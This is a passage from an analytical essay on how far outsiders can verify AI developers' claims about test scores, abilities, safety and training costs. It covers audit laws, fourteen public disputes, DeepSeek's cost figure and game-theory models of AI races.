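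Specific statements of fact are the more informative parts of the filing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic told investors it had strict guardrails and trusted access programmes to block misuse. If it had no such programmes, it would have made a false statement in a document that carries legal liability. Investors would find it difficult to prove that the guardrails were not "strict", because the word is vaguer.

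Anyone can also compare the filing with what the company tells other audiences. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* on thezvi, thought Anthropic played down both the dangers and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it wouldn't slow down alone. Five weeks later, it announced that it was delaying pretraining without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The two positions may be compatible, since the delay was short and circumstances can change, but a listed company has to be more careful about such shifts than a private one.

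Being a public company doesn't oblige Anthropic to disclose every bad result. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't breach the main antifraud rule for traded shares, but a half-truth can. A company that never mentions its tests is therefore less exposed to liability under that rule than one that reports the successes and omits an important failure. Google, Meta and Microsoft were already subject to these rules, and OpenAI will be if it goes public.

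### Laws that send in an inspector

Suits by investors or attorneys general usually begin after something has gone wrong. A law can deter false claims that nobody yet suspects only if it requires someone to check them, and few laws do. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the enacted law requires none.

California's two newer laws regulate auditors rather than developers. Kalkar and colleagues explain that SB 813 lets organisations earn official status as independent verifiers but doesn't require developers to hire them. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register. Both laws may help customers tell a serious audit from a sham, but neither requires an audit. Connecticut's pilot programme, which allows up to five approved verifiers, gives companies an incentive to seek verification by letting those that pass use the result as supporting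 evidence in civil cases. This incentive is stronger for developers that are more worried about being sued.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits that cover their assessments of catastrophic risk. The auditors must be competent and financially independent. These audits are the nearest thing in American law to a committed inspection, but Kalkar and colleagues found no body named to approve the auditors, so developers could choose lenient ones. A developer that makes a false claim the day after an audit may also have nearly a year before the next one, and may release several new models in that time.

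Since August 2026, the European Commission has had broader powers to evaluate powerful general-purpose models. It can do this itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access through an interface or to the source code. Developers don't know when it will use these powers. That uncertainty could deter them as well as a timetable would, but only if the Commission evaluates models often enough for developers to expect it.

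The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to making independent evaluation routine. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the second exception could apply to many models. Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, though it still has to comply with the Act.

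An auditor also needs enough access to find problems. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a neutral arbitrator make binding decisions in disputes over what the auditor may see. They would also let an auditor report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a developer couldn't improve its result by withholding records.

### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence" with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary "statement of principles" that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

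Under the accord, companies also make a common public promise, including Meta, which had turned down the European code. No statute backs the accord, so a company that ignores it faces no fine, and nobody has a right to sue for the breach. Its legal effect is at most indirect. If a company told its customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC or a state could treat this as ordinary deception.

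Congress could make audits compulsory. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, under which verifiers licensed by CAISI would audit frontier models twice a year. Fathom, which promotes this kind of verification, explains in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that a verifier that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify the federal Attorney General and the attorneys general of states that had opted in. These officials could seek an injunction or penalties in court. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would also require assessments of large developers every six months, with the Commerce Department licensing the verifiers.

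Developers have proposed weaker versions. According to Fathom, OpenAI's plan from the same period would let each developer hire its own auditor and give the government only an advisory role. In June, Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block a model if outside assessors found an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's leaked draft bill was more restrictive, Kalkar and colleagues report, and would let the government act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk". Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that the draft was in some ways stronger than the FRONTIER AI Act, but that it overrode so much state law that passing it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing.

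In October the Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER AI Act had been introduced but had not advanced. In late November Senator Schatz was still objecting to any delay until the following year. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation, but an order can't repeal a state statute. The state laws remain in force unless the administration wins in court or persuades Congress to override them. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The Great American AI Act would override some state AI laws and establish regular federal audits. A federal law that overrode state laws without requiring such audits would end Illinois's annual inspections, possibly before the first one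 in 2028.

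## How the models' predictions compare with the record

By December 2026, hardly any of these laws had led to an inspection of a developer, so the disputes up to then mostly show what outsiders do when no one is required to test anything. The table lists fourteen of these disputes.

| Kind of claim, and case | Cost of testing it | Who challenged it | Did anyone test it? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
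| Test score: Llama 4 | Low for the released model, prohibitive for the hidden variants | Critics and outside researchers | Partly | Meta denied boosting scores; its former chief AI scientist later contradicted it |
| Test score: o3 on FrontierMath | Low once o3 was on sale | Epoch AI | Yes | A much lower score, on a different version of the model |
| Test score: GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 | Moderate | OpenAI, which thought the official score too low | Yes, on the public games | ARC Prize published two sets of scores for OpenAI's next flagship |
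| Test score: OpenAI's Olympiad medal | A few graders' time | A Google DeepMind researcher | Only graders whom OpenAI hired | The proofs remained open to regrading |
| Ability: GPT-5 and the Erdős problems | Almost nothing | The mathematician who lists the problems | Yes | OpenAI staff admitted the mistake |
| Ability: the 722 manuscripts | Hours to months of expert time | Mathematicians | Partly | OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14 |
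| Ability: OpenAI's perplexity scores | Prohibitive without the model and the text | Toby Ord | No | Microsoft ran the test on its own model |
| Danger: Mythos | Prohibitive without access | Sam Altman and security companies | Yes, a government institute with access | The institute confirmed a large advance, and others found that smaller models could do some of the work |
| Safeguards: Fable 5 | Low | Amazon | Yes | A suspension, then a new filter |
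| Safety: Grok 4 | Nothing for the missing system card, prohibitive for the tests behind it | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic | No | xAI published a card the next month |
| Safety: Anthropic's reports on automated research | Prohibitive without access | METR | Yes, with access | METR rejected one argument and later accepted a similar conclusion |
| Conduct: GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards | Low for the documents, high for the model's autonomy | The Midas Project | Not publicly | No known outcome |
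| Conduct: OpenAI's control of its agents | Prohibitive without records | California's Attorney General | Partly, two nonprofits on a short visit | A lawsuit |
| Inputs: DeepSeek's training cost | Prohibitive without records | Analysts and rivals | No | A later paper with more detail |

### Verdicts on the five predictions

The record supports the prediction that tests cluster where they are cheap. Outsiders at least partly tested nearly every claim that they could check without special access. Tests that needed the developer's model or records took place only when the developer granted access, and no rival published a test of another developer's unreleased model. But the expensive tests were also the ones that needed permission. A rival with unlimited money still couldn't have tested Mythos without Anthropic's consent, so the pattern is weaker evidence for the inspection game than it looks.

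No one has tested whether making claims easier to check reduces false ones. Developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, which almost anyone can rerun, matched independent runs, as predicted. But Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 services gave different answers from the Llama weights they advertised, although customers could have checked. Neither finding shows whether the same kind of claim became more accurate once it was easier to check.

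The record partly supports the third prediction. Rivals do seem to test too little, and neutral bodies have filled only part of the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models in 2025, and the table lists no test by a rival on that scale since. The UK institute, METR, Epoch AI and ARC Prize did much of the other testing, with money from governments, donors and others who didn't need to expose false claims. Even so, outsiders couldn't rerun the safeguard tests of any of the 13 companies in the transparency index.

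Nobody has yet tested whether committed inspection deters better than occasional exposure. METR's staff moved into Anthropic only in October 2026, and Illinois's audits start in 2028. The launch of GPT-6 Astra comes closest to a natural experiment, because OpenAI knew that ARC Prize would publish its own results, but one launch is far too little evidence. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 figures matched ARC Prize's, while several other figures in the same post changed during the day.

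The prediction that a rival's verbal dismissal is cheap talk is also untested. Altman's attack on Mythos fits it, since the UK institute later confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about the model's abilities, but he attacked Anthropic's motives more than its factual claims. The criticism of xAI over its missing system card was correct, but it wasn't a bare dismissal. A proper test would need a set of bare dismissals and a reliable verdict on each dismissed claim.

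### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The dispute over DeepSeek involved much argument but almost no testing. In December 2024, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model took 2,788,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips and cost an estimated $5,576,000. Willison pointed out that Meta had used 11 times as many chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a smaller model.

Heise's *DeepSeek* explains that the company calculated the cost as if it had rented its cluster of 2,048 chips, at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. DeepSeek stated that the total left out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, but many readers took it for the full price of a frontier model. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, Nvidia lost a record $600 billion of market value in one day. TechSpot attributed the loss to the claim of cheap training.

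SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 of the faster-networked H100s, which it shared with the investment firm High-Flyer. It put server spending at about $1.6 billion and operating costs at $944 million. These estimates don't contradict DeepSeek's figure. Running 20,000 chips would provide 2,788,000 chip-hours in under six days, so a company could own all that hardware and still use only $5.6 million worth of chip time on one training run. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* first called the cited numbers "not yet true", then added a correction saying it meant mostly the public's reading of them, since DeepSeek had disclosed what they excluded.

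DeepSeek's rivals gave less detail about their own costs. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. In 2023, Altman had said that OpenAI's foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million. Neither said how many chip-hours the training took, so DeepSeek's claim was easier to examine than theirs.

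Outsiders could at least check whether the reported 2,788,000 chip-hours of training for DeepSeek's V3 was physically plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek says it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip would have had to perform about 330 trillion operations per second, which is well within what an H800 can do. This check could have exposed an absurd figure, but not a moderately understated one.

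A peer-reviewed paper on R1 followed in *Nature* in September 2025. According to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, the paper reported 80 hours of training on 512 H800s. DeepSeek also acknowledged for the first time that it owned Nvidia A100 chips, which it had used in early experiments with smaller models. At $2 per chip-hour, the reported training would cost about $82,000, so the $294,000 evidently covers other steps as well. It doesn't include the cost of V3, which would bring the total to about $5.9 million, still without the failed experiments, the salaries or the purchase of the chips. Peer reviewers can judge whether such figures fit the method described, but they don't inspect the cluster's logs, and no outsider is known to have done so.

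### Claims that nobody challenged

Microsoft said it trained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days on 16,000 chips, and Anthropic said its new Fable classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Both are much the same kind of claim as DeepSeek's, and nobody seems to have disputed either publicly. Investors, customers and officials all had reasons to care about these numbers.

A list of famous disputes makes challenges look more common than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that developers published 20 system cards with 50 checkable claims each. Fourteen disputes would amount to 1.4 per cent of those claims, even if every dispute concerned a system card. Some of the remaining claims will have gone unchallenged because experts believed them, and others because no one could check them or no one read them. Some challenges also happen in private.

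### Products announced early

Software companies have a longer history of making claims about products that nobody can yet buy. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 software products that companies announced in advance and introduced between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 58 (about 47 per cent) arrived more than three months late. Software projects often run late for innocent reasons, but Bayus and colleagues concluded that some companies had deliberately announced too early to dissuade competitors from developing similar products. The trade calls such products vaporware.

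In later models, these announcements can be informative. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, treat them as cheap talk and show that a firm's concern for its reputation lets it convey part of the truth about quality. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* goes further and shows that announcements can be truthful even when there is no later penalty for a false one. An incumbent that forecasts the market well announces its real plans if this would greatly increase demand, and keeps quiet if the benefit is small. So silence from a leading developer may mean that it has a strong product coming.

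The motive for announcing early applies to AI more readily than the deterrent effect does. A small software firm in 1990 could decide not to enter a market. The leading AI developers have already committed billions, and news of a rival's strong model may make them speed up. Early announcements may do more to keep investors, staff, and customers who are thinking of switching than to deter rivals.

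The evidence is also hard to apply to AI developers' claims. Anyone can check a launch date by seeing whether the product is out that day, but a claim that an internal model can already do something gives no date to check, so a study like Bayus and colleagues' could not test it. Where developers do give release dates, someone could repeat the study for AI, but it would be just as hard to tell a bluff from optimism.

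### Races in which progress is hidden

False claims about progress do the most harm if rivals respond by cutting corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recall that Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The models disagree about whether rivals should always know each other's progress, and Einstein's remark doesn't show that they should.

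In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

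| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Both races are safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Once teams know their own, sharing that information makes the race safer if enmity is low and skill matters little, but more dangerous if enmity is higher and skill matters more. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, but has less pressure to do so if it sees that the rival is far behind.

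Emery-Xu and colleagues object that the best performer doesn't always win. In their model a state with performance k₁ beats one with k₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m measures how decisive small leads are. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1 and over 99 per cent if m is 50. When leads are less decisive, corner-cutting buys less, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. Only in highly decisive races does the order reverse. A visible gap isn't always calming, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile competitor holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up, but Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of that model, a wider gap raised the risk when hostility was high.

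In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continually, but each sees the other's progress only after a lag. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race whatever the lag. When the risk is high enough, they can sustain restraint at any lag. At intermediate levels of risk, they can do so only if the lag is short.

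Take an illustration in which safety research advances at half the speed of flat-out development. A year of flat-out development multiplies a firm's profits by about 7 and divides its rival's by almost as much. Firms discount profits at 20 per cent a year, and the annual hazard of disaster is 10 per cent whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's units, restraint is then worth 6.7 to each firm, while cheating is worth

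(e^(0.75L) − 1)/0.75 + 5e^(0.75L),

with L in years. That is 6.3 for a lag of three months and 7.9 for six, so restraint breaks down at a lag of just under four months. Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting progress before a model's release.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, are less optimistic about transparency when firms cannot restart after stopping and each suspects that the other may never stop. At moderate levels of trust, faster news can make things worse up to a point, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Beyond that point, faster news makes stopping attractive again. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a disaster that hits everyone equally doesn't deter racing at all, since a firm suffers it whether or not it went ahead itself. In Tan's model, verification slows the race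 during development but adds instability near the end.

Much of the disagreement arises because rivals learn different things in different cases. Learning how capable a competitor is can lead a developer to speed up, while learning that the competitor has slowed down can support restraint. Rivals learn mostly about capability from Pachocki's perplexity scores. METR's access at Anthropic could also show them whether a promised delay took place.

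In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 laboratory participants chose repeatedly between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent had no significant effect on their choices, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis. In exploratory analysis, participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. If developers react similarly, a believable bluff about progress could make a rival less careful. But the setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and players could not lie about their moves.

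*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games in which players could lie. The facilitators recall that players running technology firms stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally, and that deception was common even when agreements were in place. Real companies may behave better because, unlike the players, they have to face customers and courts afterwards.

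### Other explanations of the disputes

Media attention explains some of the record better than the cost of testing does. DeepSeek published its cost figure in December 2024, but the loudest argument came a month later, when Nvidia's shares fell. The cost of checking the figure had not fallen in between. The shortage of famous disputes about Midjourney, which tied for the lowest transparency score, also fits the attention explanation. Attention explains less well who went on to run a test. Mythos and the perplexity scores both drew wide coverage, and the difference was that Anthropic gave the UK institute access.

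A concern for reputation would lead companies to correct mistakes quickly, as OpenAI did with the Erdős posts and the three manuscripts. This is hard to distinguish from what the inspection game predicts, because lost trust is part of the penalty for exposure in that model. The two explanations would predict different behavior on claims that outsiders can't check. A developer that cares about its reputation among its own staff would be careful even with those claims, while one that fears only exposure would not. Outsiders can't observe this difference because they can't tell whether the claims are accurate.

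Ideology explains the row over Mythos at least as well as commercial rivalry does. Altman favoured broad release, and Sacks, who sold no competing model, made a similar accusation against Anthropic. If ideology drives such attacks, critics will make them whatever a test would cost. Loyalty to an employer could explain why researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI so readily, but not why Marks admitted faults at his own company or why the people who spoke to Mills described danger at theirs. Neither loyalty nor rivalry explains Anthropic's praise for o3.

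### Why the cases can't give a rate of bluffing

Even a random sample of fourteen claims would give only a rough estimate of how often developers bluff. If three of the fourteen were bluffs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 5 to 51 per cent. Journalists, watchdogs and rivals picked these fourteen, often because something already looked wrong, so they are far from a random sample.

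Two hypothetical industries show how badly that can mislead. Each makes 1,000 claims. In the first, 50 claims are bluffs, and 40 per cent of bluffs and 2 per cent of honest claims end in a public dispute. That produces 20 disputes over bluffs and 19 over honest claims. In the second, 300 claims are bluffs, but the companies hide them better, so only 5 per cent of bluffs end in a dispute. The rate for honest claims is still 2 per cent, so there are 15 disputes over bluffs and 14 over honest claims. About half of the disputes in each industry are over bluffs, although the second industry bluffs six times as often as the first.

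The comparison is also difficult because none of the fourteen cases includes proof that the developer knew its claim was false or unsupported. LeCun's recollection about Llama 4 comes closest to such proof. The cases also overlap, since OpenAI or Anthropic made most of the claims and the same few evaluators tested them.

Researchers could get a better estimate by starting from the claims rather than from disputes about them. They could list every statement in a year's system cards and launch posts that is checkable in principle, draw a few hundred at random, and try to test each one. This would give them the rate of false claims among those they could test, and a count of those that nobody outside the company can check.
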